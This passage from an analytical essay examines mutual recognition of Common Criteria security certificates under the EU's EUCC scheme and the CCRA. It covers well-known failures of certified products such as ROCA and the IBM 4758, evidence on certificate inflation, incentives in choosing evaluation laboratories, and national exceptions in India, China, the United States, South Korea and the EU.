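*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) turned this cooperation between governments into EU law by establishing the EUCC, which ENISA describes as based on the SOG-IS framework that 17 member states already used. Companies still waiting in the queues of the old national schemes had little time left. In its *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ*, TrustCB warned customers of the Dutch national scheme that a missed meeting might mean cancelling a project, because the scheme would close on 27 February 2026 and had few slots left.

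The regulation replaces the seven EALs with two levels based on vulnerability analysis. "Substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and 2, and "high" covers AVA_VAN.3 to 5. For AVA_VAN.4 and 5, a product must belong to one of the two technical domains inherited from SOG-IS or to a category with an approved profile, unless a national authority allows an exception. Certification bodies that issue certificates at the high level must undergo peer assessment at least every five years.

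The CCRA's general recognition stops almost exactly where the EU's high level begins, because EAL2 includes AVA_VAN.2 and EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3.

For certificates from outside the EU, Article 44 requires a formal agreement between the foreign country and the Union. The country must have:

- a public supervisory authority, independent of the bodies it supervises, with powers to investigate and impose penalties that deter
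- an independent accreditation body that uses standards equivalent to the EU's
- procedures for handling vulnerabilities, and the capacity to report new ones
- a complaints process with an effective legal remedy
- arrangements for working with EU bodies, including sharing information about certificates that may not comply

For an agreement to cover the high level, the foreign country must also have a public certification authority that performs or delegates the evaluation work under rules equivalent to the EU's, and the two sides must set up a joint mechanism equivalent to peer assessment.

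These terms are stricter than the CCRA's and also work differently. Article 44 covers countries that are willing to certify products "in accordance with this Regulation", so the EU offers to accept foreign bodies that apply European rules, but not an American certificate issued under American rules. The article also requires penalties and remedies, whereas the CCRA has no legal force and gives manufacturers no remedy. To meet these terms, NIAP would probably need new legal powers, or a partner that has them.

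The regulation doesn't mention the CCRA as a route for recognition, although it uses the version of the standard that CCRA members publish. It lets applicants reuse earlier evaluation results from the EUCC, other EU schemes and the old national schemes, but doesn't list evaluations from outside the EU.

Eurosmart (2023), speaking for European manufacturers, asked the Commission to let member states keep their existing recognition rules, mainly the CCRA, until the EUCC had an equivalent international agreement. Eurosmart (2024) still called international recognition "a significant uncertainty for the industry" and complained that the law did not provide for protection profiles recognised outside the EU. The testing company Applus+ Laboratories reported in 2024 that the EU had no such agreement with any country. It thought the existing proposal for the CCRA might not be legally acceptable,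 and noted that arrangements outside the EUCC did not cover private certification bodies or require penalties for non-compliance. ENISA and NIAP had agreed to work together on the differences.

The two systems now exist side by side, and EU states remain members of the CCRA. ENISA explains that the EU amended its scheme in December 2024 so that its move to the 2022 version of the Common Criteria would match the CCRA's timetable. A laboratory can therefore apply the same standard for both, which avoids much duplicate work even without legal recognition. But the CCRA covers only certificates that an authorising member has authorised, so a European maker still needs such a member's backing for its certificate to count in Canada or Japan.

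Little has changed so far for the Dutch ministry buying a Californian firewall. The EUCC is voluntary, so the ministry can still accept NIAP's certificate under the CCRA. If a law or purchasing rule required an EUCC certificate, the maker would have to get the firewall certified again in Europe.

### How many collaborative profiles the members produced

Under the 2014 compromise, makers could still have evaluations up to EAL4 recognised abroad, but only if the members wrote enough collaborative protection profiles. When Kurth checked in August 2013, the members' website listed 119 protection profiles, none of them collaborative. The first four collaborative profiles appeared on 27 February 2015 and covered network devices, firewalls and two parts of full-drive encryption.

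By September 2026, the members' list, CCRA's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*, had 28 entries covering about nine product families. Many entries are add-on modules or newer versions of earlier profiles. The table covers six families whose start is recorded in the official notices, and gives the time from the first recorded public step to the first published profile. Work on the first two may have begun earlier.

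| Product family | First public step | First profile | Time taken | Certified version by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network devices and firewalls | May 2014 | February 2015 | 9 months | Yes |
| Full-drive encryption | May 2014 | February 2015 | 9 months | Yes |
| USB storage devices | January 2014 | November 2020 | 6 years 10 months | No |
| Application software | March 2016 | April 2022 | 6 years 1 month | No |
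| Dedicated security components | April 2016 | September 2020 | 4 years 5 months | No |
| Databases | October 2016 | June 2020 | 3 years 8 months | Yes |

I count network devices and firewalls as two of the nine families.

The last column matters because mutual recognition does not cover a profile until a certification body has confirmed that it follows the Common Criteria. Of the 28 entries, 12 have passed that check and 16 have not. The 16 include the newest versions of the profiles for network devices, drive encryption and printers. A scheme can certify a profile together with the first product evaluated against it, but this requires someone to submit that first product.

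Progress depended heavily on the product. Network devices already had a base of agreed requirements and many interested vendors. The USB group started at about the same time. In 2014 the members expected its profile within months, but it took almost seven years.

No one seems to have used the EAL4 route. No profile on the list gives a level above EAL2+, and most give none. The members have no collaborative profile for ordinary smart cards. The nearest covers dedicated security components, which are chips or parts of chips that protect keys, and no version of it has a certificate. The profiles provided the comparable tests that the Americans wanted for several common products, but they did not restore recognition of the deep evaluations that Europe's smart-card makers buy.

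### More members and shallower recognition

CCRA membership doubled from 13 to 26 while general recognition extended to EAL4, and ten more countries joined after the members cut it to EAL2, bringing the total to 36. This timing does not fit well with the idea that a larger group can agree only on more limited recognition. SOG-IS, a much smaller group, also reduced its general recognition in 2010.

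The number of issuers probably matters more than the number of members, since a country that only accepts certificates issues none for the others to trust. The kind of evaluation also matters, because eighteen bodies can apply the same test list to a router, but far fewer can judge a laser attack on a chip. SOG-IS dealt with this by varying the depth of recognition according to the issuer and the product. The CCRA has a single limit, which every member must be able to accept for every issuer.

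Manufacturers still seek certificates at high assurance levels. In February 2026, *Certified Products* listed 36 devices that guard the edge of a network, such as firewalls and data diodes, and 26 of them had certificates at EAL4 or above. The issuers included Canada, Singapore and Turkey as well as European countries. Other CCRA members need only treat these 26 products as EAL2 unless they also meet a collaborative profile.

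Waterfall Security Solutions had one device on the list, the WF-600, certified in two countries. The WF-600 is a gateway that lets data flow in only one direction. The Netherlands certified it in May 2025 at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5, and Singapore certified the same revision at the same level ten weeks later. The company had done the same with its previous model in 2023. The list doesn't include a reason for the second certification, and the short gaps suggest that the second evaluation reused much of the first. But the CCRA required Singapore to recognise the Dutch certificate only as EAL2, so a customer there who wanted proof of resistance to highly capable attackers had good reason to ask for a Singaporean one.

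## Certified products that failed and certificates that overstated security

Some products fail soon after certification, as the Palo Alto Networks firewall did, but one such failure proves little. Critics of the Common Criteria make a broader charge of certificate inflation, meaning that certificates increase in number or stated level without a matching increase in the security they show. If the critics are right, a government that recognises foreign certificates is accepting more certificates, or higher-level ones, for the same protection.

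Certificates can overstate security in three ways. A maker may seek a high assurance level because it looks good in advertising. It may have the laboratory examine only part of the product and leave out what customers depend on. Or it may describe a product as "evaluated" when no certification body has reviewed the work. All three have happened, but some of the worst flaws turned up in products whose makers had done none of them.

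### High levels as advertising

After the September 2001 attacks, the database company Oracle began advertising its products as "Unbreakable". It claimed that each of its fourteen security evaluations represented an extra million dollars of investment in security. The campaign faded after several people found ways to break the products, according to *System Evaluation and Assurance* (Anderson, 2008). Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor of security engineering and long-standing critic of the Common Criteria, could recall no other large firm that had used evaluations in its general marketing. Most vendors wanted certificates for narrower markets, such as government purchasing and smart cards.

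A buyer also learns little from the level without knowing the requirements behind it. Anderson compared three protection profiles, all at EAL4+. The profile for the cards that German doctors and nurses use to log on to hospital systems covered physical tampering and power analysis in detail. The profile for cash dispensers stated that it "has elected not to include any security policy" and missed many problems that specialists already knew about in 1999. The profile for smart cards dealt mostly with keeping the chip's design secret, although most real attacks did not depend on knowing it.

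Microsoft's EAL4 certificate for a version of Windows in the early 2000s had a similar weakness, because the evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile. The certificate was accurate for a closed network of cooperative staff, but most Windows computers were not on one. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar et al., 2023) reports that a researcher named Shapiro used this case to show how little an assurance level means without the conditions of use. Windows NT had earlier received a C2 rating under the Orange Book, but only for workstations without disks.

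High levels can also keep competitors out. Anderson (2020) writes in *Assurance and Sustainability* that a start-up needs several million euros and several years to certify hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices in which banks store their keys. He accuses the smart-card companies of pushing for demanding requirements to raise these rivals' costs. That is his interpretation of their motives, and the companies could reply that the modules guard secrets as valuable as those on smart cards.

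### Leaving out the important part

The IBM 4758 was a hardware security module certified at level 4, the highest level of the American FIPS 140 standard. It shows the boundary problem clearly, although its certificate was not a Common Criteria one. The evaluators examined the hardware and its core software. The casing contained layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors, and anyone trying to extract the keys by force would have had to defeat them all.

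*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains that the evaluation did not cover the software that enforced what the banks cared about. Banks used the device through this software, IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture, which was supposed to ensure that no single person could obtain the most sensitive keys. In 2001 a researcher found that a series of permitted commands could get around that rule without touching the casing. The certificate was accurate, but a bank that read "level 4" as a judgement on the whole device was badly mistaken.

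Assumptions can have the same effect as a narrow boundary. Norway's certification body certified a network camera on the assumption that attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to its local network. Janovsky and colleagues conclude that the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. European rules on electronic signatures rely on certified smart cards, but the evaluation excludes the computer that shows the user what to sign. Anderson points out that malicious software on that computer can send the card a different document, and the card will produce a valid signature for it.

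Such choices are not always dishonest. If the boundary is too broad, the maker has to produce evidence about components that other companies wrote, and the evaluation stalls. The maker may also reasonably assume that a customer's company directory will handle logins. But Patel warns that enough of these assumptions can leave an evaluation with little substance, and that consultants sometimes look for the smallest claim that will earn a certificate.

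Makers can also rely on the boundary of the target of evaluation after certification. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for certified products that had known vulnerabilities. Several updates described the vulnerability as outside that boundary and gave the reasons only in a confidential report. A customer running the product would still have been exposed.

### "Evaluated" without a certification body

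The Ingenico i3300 was a payment terminal on which shoppers typed their PINs. The protection profile for such terminals required them to detect or withstand the addition of a PIN-capturing device. Murdoch and colleagues defeated the i3300 with cheap, simple tampering, and criminals were already carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published.

Companies advertised several terminals, including Ingenico's, as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers asked for the laboratory's name and the certification report, both of which should be public, but they could not find out the name and were refused the report. A licensed laboratory had examined the terminal, but no government body that could issue Common Criteria certificates had been involved. APACS, which represented British banks, ran its own approval scheme and called the terminals "Common Criteria evaluated"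 instead of "certified".

The missing step mattered because the certification body's review is the main check on the laboratory. Without that review, and with its name kept secret, the laboratory had neither a licence nor a reputation at risk. GCHQ, the intelligence agency then responsible for the Common Criteria in the United Kingdom, declined to act. According to Anderson, the agency replied that nobody had registered the evaluation with it or claimed that the terminals were certified.

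The CCRA offered no remedy either, because its members recognise certificates and this terminal had none. A foreign bank or shop could easily have missed the difference between the two words. Even Patel, a former evaluator, describes the terminal as a certified device.

### Flaws inside the certified part

In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon's security chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An attacker who had only the public half of a key could work out the private half and then impersonate its owner. The chips were certified at high assurance levels, and two of the certificates named the faulty software library as an optional part of the product. The evaluators had examined the library but missed the flaw, and they had judged the chips resistant to highly capable attackers.

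ROCA also shows how one mistake can spread from certificate to certificate. A laboratory evaluating an identity card normally relies on the chip's existing certificate instead of examining the chip again. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to one of them. A later study, *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), traced these references across 5,394 certified products. The product that the most others depended on, 77 in all, was an Infineon chip containing the faulty library.

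National authorities struggled to trace these chains. On 20 June 2017 an Austrian health-service provider sent an incident report to all EU members. The report named two affected products, both with German certificates. It also named the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's identity card had a French certificate and used a different Infineon chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the danger only in early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with the card.

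Researchers reported three more flaws in certified chips between 2019 and 2021, all of which leaked information about the chip's secret key during signing. TPM-Fail and Minerva exploited small differences in signing time, while an attack on the chip in Google's Titan security key used electromagnetic signals.

The Minerva vulnerability affected Athena's IDProtect smart card. The card had a French certificate, and so did the Atmel cryptographic software inside it. Atmel's security target described a secure set of functions and a fast set that did not protect against the kind of leak Minerva exploits. The researchers thought that the card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake. Both evaluations could have been accurate about their own product even though the card was insecure.

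### What the certificate records show

These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. To measure that, Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University in Czechia downloaded the public documents for 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, of which 1,631 were active. Their software compared the product names and versions with those in the US National Vulnerability Database. They checked 100 of the matched certificates by hand and found 89% of the matches correct.

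About 7% of the certificates (362) were for products with at least one known vulnerability. This is a minimum, because the software used to check them could find only 684 of the certified products in the vulnerability database. More than half of those 684 had a known vulnerability. But products often enter the database because somebody has reported a flaw in them, so neither figure is a fair failure rate.

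About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. The maker may already have patched the certified version, but the documents often do not show whether it did.

The researchers then tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or milder vulnerabilities, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between assurance level and number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Average severity had a correlation of −0.28 with assurance level and −0.34 with the depth of vulnerability analysis alone. Products with higher levels had about as many known flaws as the others, but the flaws were less serious on average. Deeper evaluation may be the reason, or more careful makers may seek higher levels.

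This comparison left out smart cards because their makers rarely report flaws to the public database. The researchers found only 23 smart-card certificates with a vulnerability, all traced to ROCA or the Titan flaw.

The stated levels have risen. The Spanish testing laboratory jtsec, part of the Applus+ group, counts new certificates each year. The table compares its figures for 2019 with those in its *CC Statistics 2024*.

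| Stated level of new certificates | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| EAL1 to EAL3 | 21% | 13% |
| EAL4 | 20% | 16% |
| EAL5 to EAL7 | 21% | 33% |
| Protection profile with no level | 37% | 39% |

The number of new certificates grew as well, from 249 in 2014 to 382 in 2024, with a peak of 470 in 2023.

These trends do not prove inflation. Smart cards and similar devices accounted for 72% of the active certificates at EAL4 or above in November 2023, according to Janovsky and colleagues, and laws on passports and identity cards require high levels for many of them. The rise at EAL5 and above may therefore mostly reflect demand for secure chips. It is unknown whether the chips also became more secure, because the vulnerability database hardly covers them. For other products, the link between assurance level and vulnerability severity is evidence that the levels are not meaningless.

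Some of the growth in the number of certificates comes from products with modest security claims. Over the five years to 2024, 21% of all profile-based certificates used the protection profile for printers, copiers and similar office machines, more than any other profile. Anderson remarks that a certified fax machine does not encrypt faxes and just behaves as people expect a fax machine to.

Makers also have less freedom than they once had to choose their own requirements, because more products now claim conformance to a protection profile, which makes it harder to leave out important functions. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, by Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, examined 1,876 security targets about a decade ago and found that on average only 14% of products claimed conformance to any profile. jtsec put the share at 85% among new certificates in 2024. The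 two studies used different methods, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Who chooses the laboratory

The US government paid for Orange Book evaluations itself and had no reason to be lenient with makers. Under ITSEC, makers chose and paid the laboratory themselves, and the Common Criteria kept this arrangement. Anderson calls the change "pernicious" because it encourages makers to look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, charges the least or finishes soonest.

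A laboratory that cuts corners can in theory lose its licence, but in 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which this had happened. They also reported that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business because of those standards.

Other industries have arranged the incentives differently. In the independent checks NASA adopted for manned space flight, a competitor of the company that built the system looks for faults, and its pay depends on how many it finds.

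To see how the pressure works, suppose a firewall has ten serious faults, and its maker must fix every fault the laboratory finds. The maker loses $100,000 in profit for each month it waits for a certificate, and each remaining fault will cost its customers $150,000 in total.

| | Strict laboratory | Lenient laboratory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fee | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Time needed | 12 months | 8 months |
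| Profit lost while waiting | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |
| **Total cost to the maker** | **$1,500,000** | **$1,000,000** |
| Serious faults found | 8 | 4 |
| Cost of remaining faults to customers | $300,000 | $900,000 |

The strict laboratory is better overall, because the combined cost is $1.8 million instead of $1.9 million. But the maker saves $500,000 by using the lenient one, while its customers bear the extra losses. The maker would choose the strict laboratory only if it had to pay more than five-sixths of what the faults cost its customers. Customers cannot reward it for that choice, because both laboratories' work leads to the same certificate. After losing enough orders, the strict laboratory will be tempted to shorten its tests.

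Suppose the two laboratories are in different countries. Without recognition, a maker that wants to sell in the strict laboratory's country has to pass its tests, and the lenient laboratory affects only buyers in its own country. Under a recognition agreement, a certificate from the lenient laboratory lets the maker sell in every member country. Buyers in the strict country then get firewalls with six serious faults instead of two, although their own laboratory and certification body have changed nothing. If their government responds by making its evaluations tougher, more makers will go abroad, and the most lenient issuer can end up setting the standard for all members.

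The CCRA's EAL2 limit reduces some of this damage, because other members do not have to recognize an EAL5 certificate above EAL2 if a weak certification body granted it too easily. But they must still accept it at EAL2, and the maker can still advertise the product as EAL5.

Evaluations seem to differ in strictness between countries. Anderson reports that people generally consider Germany almost impossibly difficult and the Netherlands average, while Spain and Hungary let laboratories treat makers leniently. He estimates that an evaluation in Germany costs perhaps three times as much as one in Hungary. He adds that nobody inside the system can discuss these differences publicly without causing a diplomatic incident.

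He gives no measurements, though. The pressure to choose lenient laboratories is real, but makers do not behave as if leniency were all they wanted. In 2024 Germany issued 43 certificates and Spain 15, according to jtsec. Makers may prefer a laboratory that is nearby or knows their kind of product, and some customers may trust a German certificate more because it is hard to get.

The EU's new scheme may add to that pressure, because a private certification body such as atsec's can review the work of laboratories in its own corporate group, at levels up to AVA_VAN.4. The review is a weaker check when the same group earns money from both the testing and the review, and its reliability then depends heavily on the public authorities that supervise it.

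### What evaluations prevent

Defenders of the Common Criteria can fairly reply that critics blame certificates for not guaranteeing things outside their scope. Anyone who read the IBM 4758's certificate as a guarantee for the banking software had misread it. This defence is weaker when applied to people who never chose the product. Murdoch and colleagues describe banks that cited certification as evidence against customers who disputed payments, while often refusing to disclose the reports.

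Evaluations also remove faults before certification. Patel describes typical discoveries, such as a product that offers nine of the twelve encryption options its maker claims, or one that accepts a digital credential it should reject. The maker then has to correct the product or the claim. Correcting only the claim makes the certificate accurate without making the product more secure.

Laboratories' detailed reports are confidential, so the public never learns how many faults the laboratories catch. The corpus studies therefore count only the failures that got through evaluation. A fairer test would compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. Janovsky and colleagues made only a limited such comparison, and found that certified products had much the same types of flaw as open-source software.

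Certification bodies have a reason to stay strict because other members inspect them, and a body that approves everything could lose recognition for all its certificates. Such inspection seems to work best in a small group of specialists. Anderson describes the intelligence agencies behind SOG-IS as an "informal cartel" but credits them with keeping smart-card evaluations honest for a while. He thinks companies and countries have since undermined the system even in Europe.

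### Where assurance is lost

Patel's 2026 taxonomy identifies nine kinds of evaluation failure, spanning the period from the first draft of the security target to the years after certification. The examples in the table come partly from the taxonomy and partly from the cases above.

| Stage | How assurance is lost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | The security target leaves out what customers rely on | The IBM 4758's banking software |
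| Choosing a profile | The product cannot do what the profile requires | A device with no local storage for its security logs |
| Checking claims | The product behaves differently from its description | Nine encryption options instead of twelve |
| Recording evidence | The records do not show why a test passed | An encrypted connection that closes without a visible reason |
| Cryptography | The maker depends on components it does not fully understand | Minerva |
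| Functional testing | Evaluators test least where testing is hardest | Connections that the device starts itself |
| Vulnerability analysis | Limits on time, knowledge and the assumed attacker restrict the search | ROCA |
| Guidance | Customers cannot reproduce the tested configuration | A secure setting that disappears after a restart |
| After certification | The product or its settings change | An urgent security patch |

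Seven of the nine failures come from decisions the maker controls, usually made long before the laboratory starts work. For example, a company may license a chip and discover years later, during the evaluation, that the supplier will not explain how the chip generates random numbers. Makers can prevent many of these problems by preparing better, for instance by running the published tests first.

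The problems with vulnerability analysis and with change after certification come from the evaluation model itself. Evaluators have limited time to look for unknown flaws, while attackers can keep looking for as long as the product is in use. Changing who pays the laboratory would reduce the temptation to search carelessly, but even a well-paid, fully independent laboratory might have missed ROCA.

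Patel doesn't estimate how common each failure is. The taxonomy draws on public documents and on one evaluator's work at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and vulnerability analysis was the area where that evaluator had the least experience. The taxonomy is more useful for deciding what to ask about a certificate than for predicting which products will fail.

By the end of an evaluation, the laboratory knows which functions it tested thoroughly, which it could barely reach and how hard it searched for weaknesses. The certificate records only that the product is certified. The published documents contain some of the detail, but buyers rarely read them. A foreign government with secrets to protect may well decide that the certificate is not enough and have its own experts examine the product again.

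## How states kept exceptions for themselves

A CCRA member can have its own experts re-examine a certified product without breaking the arrangement. Article 3 lets a member refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with national, international or European law, and specifically mentions products that will protect classified information. The 2000 Common Criteria text had nearly the same article, so the exception is much older than the EAL2 limit.

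The exception for classified information is easy to defend. NIAP's evaluators looked for flaws in the Palo Alto firewall that an attacker with basic means could exploit. That may be enough for a ministry's office network, but a network that carries military plans attracts foreign intelligence services, which have far more time and money. SOG-IS's *Accord SOG IS de 1999* (1999) confined its similar exception to the application concerned, so a government could reject a certificate for a classified network but still had to recognise it for an ordinary office.

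The rest of Article 3 is much broader, because a member can create the legal conflict itself by passing a law. The 2000 wording covers any applicable law or regulation, even if it is newer than the arrangement or unnecessary for security.

Under Article 11, members can also stop accepting certificates after an unresolved disagreement, and no arbitrator decides who was right. A government could abuse this power to keep out a competitor's products, but it would have to argue its case to the other members, who could refuse its certificates in turn.

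Governments often don't need either article, because the CCRA doesn't oblige anyone to buy a certified product or to treat its certificate as sufficient. A state can accept an American evaluation of a firewall and still require a further test of its encryption. For the maker, this has much the same effect as a national carve-out, a rule that exempts some uses, products or suppliers from a state's promise to recognise foreign certificates.

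### India adopts the standard but not the foreign result

In 2010 India's Department of Telecommunications changed the licences of the country's telephone companies because it feared that foreign network equipment might contain hidden spying functions. Vendors would have to deposit their source code with a third party and transfer technology to Indian manufacturers. American, European and Japanese companies, supported by their governments, objected because they regarded the source code as their most valuable secret and the technology transfer as industrial policy.

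The department dropped both demands in May 2011 and required testing instead. The new licence terms let telephone companies connect only equipment that had passed tests against Indian or international security standards, such as ISO/IEC 15408 (the Common Criteria) for IT products. But from April 2013 only laboratories in India could certify the equipment. A router with a German certificate would therefore need a second evaluation, possibly against the same standard.

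The US Trade Representative pressed India to accept results from any accredited laboratory in any country. India did not agree, but it had too few laboratories and repeatedly postponed its testing requirement. During these delays, in September 2013, it became an authorising member of the CCRA. Other members now recognised Indian certificates within the arrangement's limits, while India planned to make their exporters retest telecom equipment.

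India amended its telegraph rules in 2017, which gave the testing of telecom equipment a firmer legal basis, and mandatory certification began in stages in October 2019. A government centre in Bengaluru writes the security requirements and approves the laboratories. Since June 2021, telephone companies have also had to buy new equipment from sources the government has designated as trusted. That rule followed a deadly border clash with China but doesn't name China, and the government decides on each supplier separately.

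The demand for source code returned in April 2025, when India began requiring makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit their hardware, software and source code for testing. The electronics ministry's testing directorate, STQC, has a central role in this certification. It also runs the Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme, according to the scheme's *International Partners*, so it both takes part in mutual recognition and enforces one of the exceptions to it.

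### China narrows its rule and then widens it again

China announced in January 2008 that, from May 2009, thirteen kinds of security product, including firewalls, secure operating systems and smart-card software, would need a Chinese certificate to be sold in the country. The stated purpose was to protect national security.

The rule would have required foreign makers to give Chinese laboratories details of their source code and encryption. The makers feared these details would reach the Chinese state or Chinese competitors. The United States, the European Union and Japan objected, partly through the World Trade Organization (WTO). In April 2009 China postponed the rule by a year and limited it to government purchases.

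The companies welcomed this because they could keep selling to private customers without the certificate. It also left the rule largely outside trade law. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must, whenever possible, accept foreign test results that give equivalent assurance. That agreement doesn't cover specifications that governments set for their own purchases. A separate WTO agreement does, but China had not joined it.

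China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, extended compulsory checks to the whole market again. Makers cannot sell listed "critical network equipment" or specialised security products until a qualified Chinese institution has certified or tested them. The first list included routers, switches, servers and firewalls. In 2023 the authorities merged this system with an older sales licence from the police ministry, which spared makers one of two overlapping procedures. The law also calls for mutual recognition of certification and test results among Chinese bodies, so that they do not duplicate one another's work.

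China is not a member of the CCRA, so none of this broke a promise to recognise certificates. The foreign governments could rely only on trade law and diplomatic pressure, which won them a delay and eight years of narrower rules.

### Extra checks in the United States and South Korea

The United States has long had its own extra requirement for encryption. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use modules validated under FIPS 140. A mistake in encryption software can make it nearly useless without any visible sign, and an ordinary agency cannot find the mistake. NIST, which runs the validation programme with Canada's cyber security agency, therefore treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

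The requirement applies equally to American and foreign makers. The current version, FIPS 140-3, follows an international standard, and laboratories outside the United States can do the tests if the American accreditation programme approves them. NIST and its Canadian partner still make the final decision on every module, so the United States accepts foreign laboratories but not foreign certificates.

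Makers, including American ones, complain mainly about delay. Modules have waited more than a year for a decision after the laboratory finished its work, and by then the maker may have replaced the software. In 2024 NIST began to issue interim validations, which require a shorter review and last two years instead of five.

A second American rule applies to national security systems, which handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. Agencies that buy commercial security products for these systems must follow NIAP's requirements, which normally means the product must be evaluated against a NIAP-approved protection profile. A German EAL4 certificate based on different requirements doesn't qualify. This is probably a main reason so few of atsec's European evaluations led to an American listing.

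South Korea is also an authorising member of the CCRA, but its National Intelligence Service separately verifies the security of equipment that government bodies buy. The US Trade Representative has complained for years that products certified in Korea could skip checks that products certified abroad had to undergo. Korea also has its own validation programme for encryption, which long required Korean encryption methods instead of AES, the method most of the world uses. A foreign maker might therefore have to rewrite part of its product just to sell to Korea's public sector.

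The Korean government relaxed a related rule for cloud services. Its certification programme had required providers to keep public-sector data on physically separate machines. In 2023 the government created a lower tier for less sensitive systems, where separation by software was enough. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all had certificates in that tier by mid-2025.

### Ownership rules for European cloud services

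EU states have argued among themselves over the same kind of exception. ENISA published the first draft of a European cloud certification scheme in December 2020. Later drafts added "sovereignty" requirements for the highest level, requiring a provider to have its head office in the EU and be free of non-EU control. According to ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme*, non-EU companies would have had to form joint ventures with European ones.

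The drafts drew on SecNumCloud, the French government's label for secure cloud services, which limits any single non-EU shareholder to 24% of a provider and all of them together to 39%. The main concern was American law, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order a company within their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if it stores the data in Frankfurt. Stronger security at the data centre does not protect the data when the company itself has to hand it over.

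France, Italy and Spain supported the requirements. The Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden and several other countries feared higher prices, less choice and a dispute with the United States, and American technology companies called the rules discriminatory. In spring 2024 a new draft dropped the requirements. Under that draft, ITPro reports, providers would only have to disclose information such as where they store data.

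The European companies that protested included cloud providers such as OVHcloud and Deutsche Telekom, which stood to gain customers. Airbus also protested, although it buys cloud services and would have had fewer providers to choose from. Its support suggests that the demand was not only about protecting an industry.

France had a further reason to resist a scheme without ownership rules. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, a European scheme replaces national schemes that cover the same services, as the EUCC did for Common Criteria certificates. France therefore risked losing its own strict label. Compromise was harder than in the CCRA, where a member can recognise a foreign certificate and still keep its additional rules.

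The dispute delayed the cloud scheme for years. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a separate law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, partly to reduce dependence on foreign providers of cloud and AI computing services. The European Parliament research service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European groups support the proposal and that complaints of discrimination come mostly from outside the EU.

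### Judging suppliers by country

The Commission had already gone further in January 2026, when it proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act. The existing law covers voluntary certification of products and services. The new one would also cover "non-technical" risks, such as a foreign state making a supplier disrupt its service or hide a vulnerability in its product, as Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) explains.

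Under the original plan, the Commission would first designate countries that raise cybersecurity concerns. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* lists the criteria, which include laws on advance vulnerability reporting, a lack of legal remedies, and state support for hackers. The first criterion closely fits China. Since September 2021, makers of network products there have had to report newly discovered flaws to a ministry within two days, usually before customers can install a fix.

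The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the remaining steps. The Commission would identify the suppliers of important equipment and check where each was established and who owned and controlled it. If a supplier did not answer in time, the Commission could assume a link to the designated country. Suppliers with such a link would have a chance to respond before going on a public list of high-risk suppliers.

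Mobile network operators would then have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. A company that broke the ban could be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission could impose similar bans in other critical sectors after considering the economic effects and whether other suppliers were available.

A supplier could apply for an exemption, but it would have to prove "the absence of any possible exercise of undue interference" by the designated country. Proving this is close to impossible for a company whose home government can give it secret orders. Even with such proof, the Commission could refuse if an exemption would harm the Union's interest. It could also grant the exemption on condition that outside auditors regularly check the safeguards.

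Test results play no part in deciding which suppliers go on the list, so a Chinese router that had survived months of attack by experts would be treated the same as an untested one. Access Partnership, a policy consultancy, criticises the plan for identifying suppliers by location and ownership instead of specific security concerns.

Designation as a high-risk supplier would automatically exclude a company from EU funding, standards work and public procurement, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). The company also could not obtain European cybersecurity certificates, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026). A supplier could therefore lose access to certification because of its owners, before any laboratory had examined its product.

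China's foreign ministry objected within two days that the plan lacked a factual basis and politicised cybersecurity, according to MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026). The first complaint has some force, since the draft does not require proof that a particular company has done wrong. But China also keeps foreign products out of sensitive systems on security grounds.

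Many EU governments disliked the plan for a different reason. They regard national security as their own responsibility and did not want the Commission to decide which countries were dangerous. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report from May, records that several states had formal reservations about how the Commission would identify high-risk suppliers. Several also asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU could adopt such rules under its powers over the internal market. They broadly welcomed the changes to certification, which would remain voluntary. *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* (Tar, 2026) reported that by July governments were asking for a greater role in decisions on suppliers, countries and emergency measures.

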